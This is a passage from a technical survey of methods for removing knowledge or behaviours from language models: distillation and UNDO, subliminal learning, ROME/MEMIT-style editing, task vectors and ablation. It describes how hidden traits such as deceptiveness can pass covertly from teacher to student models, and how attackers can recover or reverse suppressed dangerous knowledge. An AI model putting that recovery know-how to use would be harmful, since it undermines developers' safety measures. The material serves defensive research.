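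The discarded components are small, but they don't necessarily hold dangerous knowledge, and removing them may not make the model worse. In 2023, Sharma, Ash and Misra introduced layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), which simplifies the matrices in chosen layers, as a way to improve reasoning. Compression therefore may not be a reliable way to make a model less capable. There is less evidence about safety. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), which examines privacy, robustness, ethics and fairness in models compressed this way, describes the trade-off as underexplored.

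### Removing memorised text through loss curvature

A related method chooses components by their effect on the loss instead of their size. It measures this effect by curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues used the method to stop models from reciting passages of their training data in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025).

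The loss on a memorised passage has high curvature in some directions, because a small change to the weights along them spoils the recitation. But these directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one of 1,000 memorised passages and 0 for the rest. Its average curvature is 0.1. A direction that contributes to ordinary grammar might have a curvature of 1 for every passage, so its average is ten times higher. Removing the directions with low average curvature should damage memorised passages more than general skills.

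The procedure works on one weight matrix at a time and starts from the same two matrices, A and S, as Grosse and colleagues' EK-FAC:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model to calculate A (for the layer's activations) and S (for its gradients).
2. Rewrite the weight matrix in terms of pairs of directions, one from S and one from A.
3. Give pair (*i*, *j*) the score λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ is the variation along the gradient direction and μⱼ the variation along the activation direction.
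4. Keep the highest-scoring pairs until they account for a chosen share of the total, such as 60%.
5. Set the rest to zero and convert the matrix back.

The new matrix is as large as the old one, so this method uses the same idea as compression but saves no memory. Merullo and colleagues edited three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B and compared the result with ordinary SVD and with BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that needs examples of the text to forget. Perplexity, in the last column, measures prediction error on ordinary text.

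| Method | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotes recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

BalancedSubnet worked well on text similar to its training examples but much less well on the quotes, which were not among them. The curvature method worked on both, but SVD did almost as well, so the results for the 7-billion-parameter model show little benefit from measuring curvature. The benefit was clearer in a 1-billion-parameter model, which still reproduced 27.7% of the quotes after the curvature edit and 39.6% after SVD. Neither the curvature method nor SVD trains on examples, though the researchers used memorised passages to decide which layers to edit.

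The edit affected other abilities very unevenly. These are the shares of the original scores that remained:

- logical reasoning: 95% to 106%
- questions with the source text in the prompt: 93% to 99%
- factual questions answered from memory: 74% to 86%
- mathematics: 66% to 74%

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rarer facts than on common ones. It dropped by 78% on the names of company chief executives but hardly changed on the largest city in each country.

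This edit might also weaken a dangerous fact that appears in only a few documents, if that fact depends on low-curvature directions. But it would weaken many harmless facts too, because it targets rare facts rather than dangerous ones, and the model would still answer most factual questions. Merullo and colleagues did not test the edit on hazardous knowledge. They don't claim to have fully removed the memorised text, and they expect that further training would probably bring it back. Even changing the position of the prompt doubled the average length of the exact recitations, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

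### Distillation

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. For each token in a body of text, the teacher gives a probability to every possible next token. The student's loss measures how far its own probabilities are from these:

L = Σ p_teacher(v) · ln( p_teacher(v) / p_student(v) )

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and the loss is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Some developers use a simpler version, in which the teacher generates text and the student trains on it as ordinary data.

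Distillation alone is no more selective than the other techniques. If the teacher answers questions about pathogens and the training text covers the subject, the student will learn to answer them too. Unlike the other techniques, though, distillation passes on only what shows in the teacher's outputs, so a capability that is present in the teacher's weights but never affects its outputs should not be able to reach a student with randomly initialised weights.

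Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the oracle, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

Both students learned to match the oracle's outputs almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained them on Korean for 500 steps, the student that had started from the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the one that had started from random weights, which took about as long as the oracle. They saw the same pattern in models trained to do addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division.

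This is some of the clearest evidence that finetuning can hide a capability without removing it. Unlearning methods usually try to make a model's outputs resemble those of a model that never saw the forget data. In this experiment, the finetuned student's outputs matched those of such a model almost exactly, but the student still kept much of its ability in Korean.

### Unlearning before distillation

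In practice, developers have no oracle (a model trained on perfectly filtered data) to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model instead. They first suppressed a model's Korean, or its multiplication and division, with one of three finetuning methods: gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU. They then distilled the unlearned model into a randomly initialised one of the same size. The distilled models relearned the missing skills far more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the oracle.

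The quality of the unlearning still mattered. Before distillation, MaxEnt left the arithmetic model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from the RMU model was less resistant to relearning. This makes sense, since the student can learn any multiplication that the teacher still does correctly.

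The unlearning step needed labels on only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labelling all of it. The distillation text can stay unlabelled because the teacher's outputs contain little information about the unlearned subject. The protection therefore depends on suppressing the capability in every context that might appear in that text. For example, if the teacher still produces information about pathogens when the text is a forum post, the student could learn it.

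### Resetting only part of the model

Training a student from random weights takes about as much work as pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed a method called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · noise

The constant α determines how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the random noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 with a noise value of −0.3 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.3), or 0.182. Setting both constants to 1 resets the model completely. The student then trains on the unlearned model's outputs until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the retain set or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

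Higher values of α made the models more resistant to relearning, but the repair took longer. An α of 0.2 was enough to help for Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The amount of noise had much less effect than α. UNDO also resisted relearning better than RepNoise and other methods designed to do so.

At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and Lee and colleagues report that it used 60% to 80% of the compute. However, they counted training steps, which leaves out the computation needed to run the teacher during distillation. Running a model takes roughly a third as much computation as training it, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third to the compute for each step. UNDO would then need between 80% and 107% of the compute for retraining. Its main advantage over retraining may therefore be that it needs less labelling.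 The method is most attractive to developers who already plan to distil a model, because they only have to add the unlearning step.

The results are weaker for hazardous knowledge. The researchers applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a publicly available model with about 2 billion parameters, and tested it on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. They used an α of 0.25 and no noise, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. Relearning became slower in every case, but the models scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off.

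One likely reason is that the distillation used very little text, equal to 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining corpus. A company with more computing power could do much better, though nobody has shown this publicly with a large model. The students were also the same size as their teachers, so the experiments don't show what happens when a developer distils a model into a smaller one.

### Subliminal learning

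Distillation has another weakness: a student can pick up its teacher's traits from data that seem to have nothing to do with them. This is called subliminal learning. Alex Cloud, one of the researchers behind both gradient routing and UNDO, was the first author of the 2025 paper that reported it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

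1. Tell the teacher in its system prompt that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Finetune the student on the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers that it is the cat. Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but less consistently in open-weight models.

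The original explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's should then also move its weights toward the teacher's, even when the text is about something else. Cloud et al. found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the teacher's activations. This direction also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and the student learns a similar direction from them. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which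 would explain why traits rarely pass between them.

The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model to prefer wolves, using LoRA and Qwen's default system prompt. The model named the wolf 50.4% of the time with that prompt but 12.9% of the time with no system prompt, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. The preference also disappeared when they finetuned all the weights, so they concluded that the effect is a by-product of LoRA.

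Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They produced subliminal learning in Pythia-160M, a small open-weight model, while finetuning all its weights. They also tested how much the starting weights matter, using versions of Pythia that differed in starting weights, training data order or both. The table compares students of biased teachers with control students, which trained on numbers from unbiased models. The last column gives the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal for the runs that beat every control.

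| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but in Pythia they made the effect much stronger. In OLMo models, however, sharing the training corpus mattered slightly more than sharing the starting weights. Transfer was again much stronger when teacher and student were the same model. All of these models are small, and some of the training that strengthened the effect also made them worse at predicting ordinary text.

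Filtering the teacher's outputs by meaning would not reliably prevent this. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, and Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect, though OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. Distillation on the teacher's full probabilities, which UNDO uses, transferred preferences in fewer training steps than training on the teacher's written answers.

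This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' results. In their experiments, students with random starting weights did not noticeably inherit the teacher's hidden knowledge of Korean. A preference for an animal may need only one direction in the activations, whereas a language or a field of science presumably needs far more. Subliminal learning is a more obvious risk for tendencies, such as a teacher's willingness to deceive its users, than for knowledge of this kind.

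The risk is probably greatest with a partial reset. When α is 0.25, the student keeps three quarters of every weight, so it shares most of its starting point with the teacher. Nobody has tested whether UNDO passes on unwanted traits in this way, so a developer who suspects the teacher has such traits has a reason to spend the compute on a full reset, or to distil into a model from another family. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that either choice would reduce the transfer without reliably preventing it.

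## Editing stored facts and behaviours in the weights

Model editing computes a small change to a few weight matrices. The change should give the model a new answer to one kind of question and leave its other answers unchanged, whereas compression works on the whole model and can't single out one fact. Researchers developed model editing mainly to correct wrong or outdated facts without retraining. A developer could also try to use it to delete a private address or a dangerous fact, but the results for deletion are less encouraging.

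### A weight matrix as a store of facts

The best-known editing methods rely on the view that MLP layers work like lookup tables. An MLP layer multiplies its input by one weight matrix, suppresses the weak results, and multiplies the rest by a second matrix. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) argued that the first matrix contains keys, each of which detects a pattern in the text, and the second contains values, which determine the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

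Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the second matrix as a single store. If *k* is the list of numbers that reaches this matrix when the model reads "Space Needle", and *v* is the list that encodes what the model recalls about the tower, then

W · k ≈ v

The same matrix W has to map keys to values for every subject it stores facts about. To edit a fact, a developer changes W so that it maps the old key to a new value.

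### Locating a fact by causal tracing

Meng and colleagues first looked for the layers that matter most when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
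3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

If restoring a single activation brings back much of the probability of "Seattle", that activation is important for recalling the fact. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At this token, restoring the MLP layers' outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention layers' outputs recovered only 1.6.

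### The ROME edit

Rank-one model editing (ROME), from the same paper, changes one matrix in one of these middle layers. For example, a developer could use it to make the model output "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is.

The program first computes the key. It puts about 50 short random openings in front of "Space Needle", records the input to W at the last token of the name each time, and averages these inputs. Averaging makes the key less dependent on the rest of the sentence.

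The second step is to find the value, without yet changing any weights. Gradient descent searches for an output of W that would make the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

The last step is to insert the new pair:

W_new = W + Λ · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

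The term v − Wk is the difference between the value the developer wants and the value W currently gives for the key k. The matrix C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and the researchers estimate it from Wikipedia. The update is "rank-one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. The row measures how closely an input resembles the key, and the update adds the column to the output in proportion to that resemblance.

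An example with two dimensions shows what this does to other facts. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged, and let the key be (1, 0) and the new value (0, 1). Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It has these effects:

- (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), as intended
- (0, 1) still gives (0, 1), because it has nothing in common with the key
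- (0.8, 0.6) gives (0, 1.4), although it gave (0.8, 0.6) before

The third input might stand for another tower in Seattle. It resembles the edited key, so it receives 80% of the change.

C is meant to reduce this damage for common keys. Suppose that ordinary text contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.8, 0.6) nine times. Multiplying each key by its own transpose and adding the results gives a C with rows (6.76, 4.32) and (4.32, 4.24). With this C, the edit moves the common key (0.8, 0.6) only to (0.61, 0.79). But protecting the common key damages the rare key (0, 1), which the first version left unchanged and this one moves to (1.02, −0.02).

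Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements. After single edits to GPT-2 XL, the model almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, including on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the model preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. Finetuning one layer lowered this to 40.4%. Human raters found text from the ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than text from models finetuned in a more restrained way.

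ROME edits work in one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's most famous landmark, which needs a separate edit. If a developer edits a model to stop it giving a person's address, the model might still give the person's name to anyone who types in the address.

### Does tracing find where the fact is?

Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject, which matched the tracing results. They took this as evidence that the facts are stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit.

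An edit can succeed without changing the place where the model stores the old fact. Each MLP layer adds its output to a running total that later layers use, so a strong enough signal for the new answer, "Paris", from one layer can outweigh signals for the old answer, "Seattle", from several others. A successful edit therefore shows that a developer can write a new answer at that layer, but not that the old answer was stored there or has been removed.

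The difference matters a great deal for deletion but hardly matters for correcting an error, which only requires the model to give the right answer.

### Editing thousands of facts

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model). Within a layer, the update is

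Δ = R · K₁ᵀ · (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the facts to edit, R contains the differences between their desired and current values, and C₀ contains the statistics of existing keys, scaled to control how strongly the method protects old facts. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), MEMIT differs from ROME mainly because it finds the best compromise between new and old facts, whereas ROME enforces the new value exactly. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ as the identity matrix, a single MEMIT update would send (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), halfway to its target.

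Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid this compromise. They estimate the keys that need protection from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and look for the null space, the directions in which these keys have almost no component. A projection matrix P then restricts the update to those directions:

Δ = R · K₁ᵀP · (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ contains the keys from earlier edits, which the method is also meant to preserve, and I is the identity matrix. For a protected key *k₀*, P · *k₀* is zero, so the update can't change the output for that key.

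In the example, protecting (0.8, 0.6) leaves it exactly where it was. But (0, 1) then has to move to (1.33, −0.33) for the edit to (1, 0) to succeed fully, which is a larger shift than the edit itself. Protecting (0, 1) as well would make the edit impossible, because no free direction would be left. A real layer has thousands of dimensions and so has much more room, but every protected fact and every edit uses some of it.

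The table shows CounterFact results from the MEMIT and AlphaEdit papers. In the first test, MEMIT inserted all 10,000 facts at once. In the second, the researchers applied 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

| Model and number of edits | Method | Prefers the new answer | Same, rephrased | Similar facts unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 10,000 | None | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| | ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
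| | MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, 2,000 | None | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| | ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| | MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

These scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model that had lost all knowledge of both would score about 50%. ROME's results on GPT-J fit this pattern. MEMIT's failure on Llama 3 seems to be due more to the model than to the repeated batches, because GPT-J still scored 98.6% with MEMIT in the same test.

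AlphaEdit is clearly better on Llama 3, but the edited model still loses about a quarter of its original score on similar facts. The mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled keys, which may not include those for facts about subjects closely related to an edited one.

### Deleting a sensitive fact

A developer can use an editing method to delete a fact by replacing the stored answer with one such as "I don't know". *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compared five editing methods with four unlearning methods and found that some editing methods did well, especially on facts from pretraining. The unlearning methods did better on facts from finetuning. ROME, MEMIT and gradient ascent sometimes left the model unusable.

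This result is useful because Deeb and Roger found that facts from pretraining were especially hard to remove by unlearning. But a model that says "I don't know" may still have the fact, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* classes editing as behavioural suppression for exactly the facts it targets. In 2023, Patil and colleagues found that facts deleted by editing could still be recovered. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also cites work in which carefully written prompts made edited models return to their original answers.

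This is unsurprising given how ROME works. It computes its key from the subject's name, so someone who describes the subject without naming it may bypass the edit. It also doesn't search for other copies of the fact or for other layers that help to recall it.

An edit may even help an attacker find what was changed. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of a ROME update can reveal the edited layer, and how the edited matrix can reveal the type of fact changed. If the original weights are public, the attacker can more easily download them instead.

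### Editing behaviour instead of facts

Some researchers have tried to make models less toxic by editing them. Detoxifying with intraoperative neural monitoring (DINM), a 2024 method, compares a model's activations on a safe and an unsafe answer to the same harmful request. It then uses gradient steps to adjust the weights in the layer where the activations differ most, until the model favours the safe answer. Because it uses gradient steps, DINM is closer to finetuning one layer than to ROME's formula.

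ROME itself is harder to apply to a tendency, because it needs a subject to compute a key from. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to moral judgements, uses the last token of the phrase that describes an action. This is a reasonable substitute when the target is the model's judgement of one action. A habit of insulting people has no such phrase, since an insult can follow almost any prompt, and a developer would have to find a change that works for all those prompts.

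### Subtracting a task vector

Ilharco and colleagues proposed a simpler way to change a behaviour in 2022. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights before and after finetuning on some task. Adding it to the original weights strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it should weaken the behaviour. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes how to use this for unlearning:

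1. Finetune a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits.
2. Subtract the original weights from the copy's weights to get the task vector.
3. Subtract the task vector from the original weights.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, adds a constant λ to control the strength of the change:

θ_new = θ_original − λ · (θ_finetuned − θ_original)

If finetuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.58 and λ is 1, the new weight is 0.42.

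Task vectors are only partly an alternative to finetuning, because subtracting the vector needs no training but creating it does. To remove dangerous knowledge, a developer first has to make a temporary model that has more of it. If this finetuning mostly adds a "wrapper", as in Jain and colleagues' experiments, the task vector may capture the wrapper more than the knowledge underneath. Subtracting the vector would then suppress the knowledge without removing it. An attacker who finetuned the treated model on the forget set would probably push the weights back in much the same direction.

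*SoK* describes subtraction as theoretically effective when the task to forget is irrelevant to the tasks to keep, or contradicts them. Dangerous biology meets neither condition because it overlaps so much with ordinary biology. According to *SAGE* (2026), the results also depend heavily on the finetuning settings and on λ. One remedy, NegMerge, finetunes several copies with different settings and subtracts only the changes that have the same sign in all of them. *SAGE* takes a finished vector and reduces the parts that most disturb the model's activations on a retain set.

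### Do edited models understand the new fact?

If an edit changes what a model knows, the model should be able to use the new fact in other ways. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also say that visitors pay in euros. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that edited models often fail at such reasoning, but they used much simpler tests in their own experiments to rule out poor reasoning as the cause of failure.

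In one example, an edit changes an actress's mother tongue from French to English. When the edited model had to complete a sentence saying that her mother tongue "is not", it still answered "English". All nine editing methods tested failed on such negated prompts, across four datasets and two edited models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The methods also did much worse when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false.

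The first result alone would be weak evidence of a problem with editing, because language models can have trouble with the word "not". The reverse experiment is stronger evidence. When the researchers edited in the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English and then asked what it is, the model again tended to answer "English". The edit seems to have linked her name to the word "English" largely regardless of the sentence's meaning.

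Liu and colleagues conclude that this problem is intrinsic to precise editing, which searches for the smallest change that produces the target word. Their experiments support this for the methods they tested, but don't rule out that a method trained on negated examples would do better.

### Tests under realistic conditions

Published success rates also depend on lenient tests. The usual test feeds the model the correct answer token by token, so one mistake can't lead to another. It also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, so nonsense after that point doesn't count. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let models write their own answers to questions they had previously got wrong and used another language model to grade them. The table shows the results for single edits to Llama 3 8B. FT-M is a form of finetuning, and WISE and GRACE store new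 facts in added modules.

| Method | Usual test | Realistic test | Realistic test, rephrased question |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 56.0% | 57.6% |
| ROME (refined version) | 98.7% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 56.6% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 13.8% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 10.3% |

The paper's best-known figure is an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. That average is for Llama 2 and includes WISE and GRACE, two methods whose edited models often gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information. The other four methods averaged 52%, which is still poor for a single edit.

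Finetuning did about as well as ROME and MEMIT on rephrased questions, so a developer with one fact to correct may gain little from the more elaborate methods. These figures are only indirect evidence about deletion, because they measure how often a model gives the new answer, and a model that gives a different wrong answer still hasn't revealed the old one.

### What many edits do to a model

The damage from edits also accumulates. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-J one fact at a time and found that both ROME and MEMIT increasingly changed neighbouring facts and undid earlier edits, though MEMIT undid just over a third as many as ROME. Yang and colleagues found that average success under realistic conditions fell to about 10% after only 1,000 sequential edits.

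AlphaEdit is supposed to prevent this. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed its main scores at 2,000 edits on the three original models. AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, where the edited model preferred the new answer 99.8% of the time. It failed on Phi-3 (48.9%) and Gemma-2-2B (45.3%), possibly because these models arrange or rescale their MLP layers differently.

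The edited models also wrote incoherent text, even though their probability scores were excellent. Suresh and Hariharan traced some of this to a likely fault in the original code. Their workaround appeared to fix the unedited models but not the edited ones, and they could not tell whether the remaining incoherence came from the software or the editing.

They then continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only 48% to 49% of the time. GPT-J was back at 97.8% by 10,000, which is hard to believe, since another 5,000 edits should not repair a damaged model. The researchers acknowledge that this may be an artefact of the evaluation. Other tests show the damage more clearly. Llama 3 8B's score on a general knowledge test fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by the end, and its score on XSTest, which here covered both harmful requests and harmless ones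 that look suspicious, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. A developer who deleted thousands of dangerous facts this way could therefore end up with a model that is worse at deciding what to refuse.

### Which targets suit editing

Editing is best suited to a few exact facts, each with a named subject and a short answer. For example, a company that hosts a chatbot might use it to stop the model from giving out someone's home address. The company can write separate edits for the likely phrasings and for the reverse question of who lives at that address, then check that the model still answers questions about similar people. Suppressing the address may be enough if the company only hosts the model, but if it also releases the weights, it should assume that someone can recover the address.

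A whole field of knowledge is a much worse target for editing. O'Brien and colleagues' filter drew on 24,453 papers related to biological threats. Even one edit per paper would be more than twice the 10,000 edits at which Llama 3 lost most of its general knowledge score, and each paper contains many facts. The developer would also have to list every fact in advance, including those nobody has thought to ask about.

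Skills fit the method even less well. The MEMIT paper explicitly excludes procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something) and tests only facts that link a subject to an answer. A model's ability to write code that exploits a security flaw is not retrieved through a single name, so a developer has no key to edit.

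## Ablating neurons, directions and features

Ablation aims to remove a behaviour or capability by finding the parts of the network most responsible for it and switching them off. The developer then checks what else has stopped working. Ablation requires only examples of the target behaviour or capability, while model editing requires a named subject, such as a person or a landmark. Pruning for size instead removes the parts that matter least to the model's general performance. Gradient routing avoids the need to search for the parts responsible for a capability by fixing in advance where it will form, but that doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

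### Finding the responsible parts

The simplest way to find what to ablate is to compare activations on the forget set and the retain set. A neuron that is very active on computer code and almost inactive on other text probably helps the model write code. But a neuron can be active without affecting the answer, so researchers then switch it off and see what changes. They can also use gradient descent to search for a small set of parts whose removal disrupts the target behaviour.

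The result of an ablation depends on how researchers do it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including which kind of component to switch off, at which tokens, and what value to replace it with. A finding that a neuron doesn't matter therefore applies only to the way researchers switched it off.

### Zero, mean and directional ablation

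Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a sample of text. Suppose a neuron has an average value of 5 and rises to 6 when the text is insulting. Mean ablation moves it from 6 to 5, which removes its signal about the insult but leaves it at a normal value. Zero ablation moves it to 0, a value that later layers may never have received before, so any damage could come from the unusual value rather than the loss of information. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) puts the two on a common scale and treats them as different doses of the same intervention. For a neuron that is inactive on most text, the average is close to zero, so the two methods have nearly the same effect.

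Many concepts don't have a neuron of their own and correspond instead to a direction in the activations. Directional ablation removes only the part of an activation *x* that lies along such a direction. If **r** is a vector of length 1 that points along it, then

x_new = x − (**r** · x) **r**

Take **r** = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1):

- the amount of x along **r** is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2
- the part to remove is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)
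- the result is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new activation has no component along **r**, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Components perpendicular to **r** do not change.

A developer can apply this formula each time the model runs or build it into the weights. The permanent version changes every matrix W that adds to the model's running total:

W_new = W − **r** **r**ᵀ W

This applies the first formula to each column of W, so the matrix can no longer write anything along **r**. For example, the column (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6). *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two versions give the same outputs.

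### Steering at run time

Steering also uses a direction, but it adds a fixed amount of it to the activations:

x_new = x + α **r**

With α = −2, the activation (2, 1) again becomes (0.8, −0.6). But (0.8, −0.6), which ablation would leave unchanged because it has no component along **r**, becomes (−0.4, −2.2). Steering therefore changes activations even on text unrelated to the target, unless the developer adds a rule for when to apply it. Too much steering also damages the model, as the experiments with 4chan text showed.

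A company can adjust the strength of steering, use it in only some conversations, and turn it off if it causes trouble. Steering can also strengthen a behaviour, which ablation can't. But like the activation redirection described in the first section, it protects only a hosted model. A permanent ablation stays in the file that people download, although they can still train the model further.

### Cutting a few connections to reduce toxic output

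In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) tried to make GPT-2 Small less toxic by cutting connections within the model. (Their method is unrelated to the finetuning method of the same name.) They described the model as a network of 158 parts, mostly attention heads and MLP layers, with 11,611 connections between them. Cutting a connection stops one part from receiving another's output but leaves that output available to the rest of the network, so it is a narrower change than removing the whole part.

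They gave each connection a number *w* between 0 and 1. The receiving part then sees a mixture of the real value *v* and a replacement μ, which is either zero or an average:

value received = w · v + (1 − w) · μ

Gradient descent adjusted these numbers while the model's own weights stayed fixed. The objective favored low loss on ordinary web text, high loss on toxic 4chan posts, and few cuts. The researchers then rounded each *w* to 0 or 1, which produced 12 cuts when the replacement was zero and 84 when it was the average.

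In the table, toxicity is an automatic score from 0 to 1 for the model's continuations of toxic prompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary text that follows a toxic passage.

| Method | Toxicity | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 4.95 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
| 12 connections set to zero | 0.328 | 5.03 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
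| 84 connections set to their average | 0.280 | 4.90 | 4.18 | 4.52 |
| Subtracting a task vector | 0.351 | 5.36 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Finetuning on the same goal | 0.009 | 11.82 | 4.24 | 7.40 |

Cutting about one in a thousand of the model's connections lowered toxicity by more than a quarter, with almost no side effects. Finetuning nearly eliminated toxic output, but it made the model much worse at continuing sensibly after someone else wrote something offensive, which a chatbot often has to do.

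The paper also reports a larger effect on prompts that the researchers picked because the original model's continuations scored above 0.9 for toxicity. On these prompts, 12 cuts lowered toxicity from 0.944 to 0.567. If the continuations were sampled randomly, the original model would probably also have scored lower on a second try, so the average over all prompts is a more reliable measure of the effect.

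The loss on toxic text barely changed, although the search was designed to raise it, and with 84 cuts it fell slightly. The edited model wrote less toxic text but could still predict what an abusive forum user would write next, so the method changed the model's behaviour without removing the capability.

### Removing neurons by task

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, went after a capability, the ability to write code. They measured a neuron's importance to a dataset by its average activation, ignoring the sign, and gave each neuron the score

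score = importance to the forget set / (importance to the retain set + ε)

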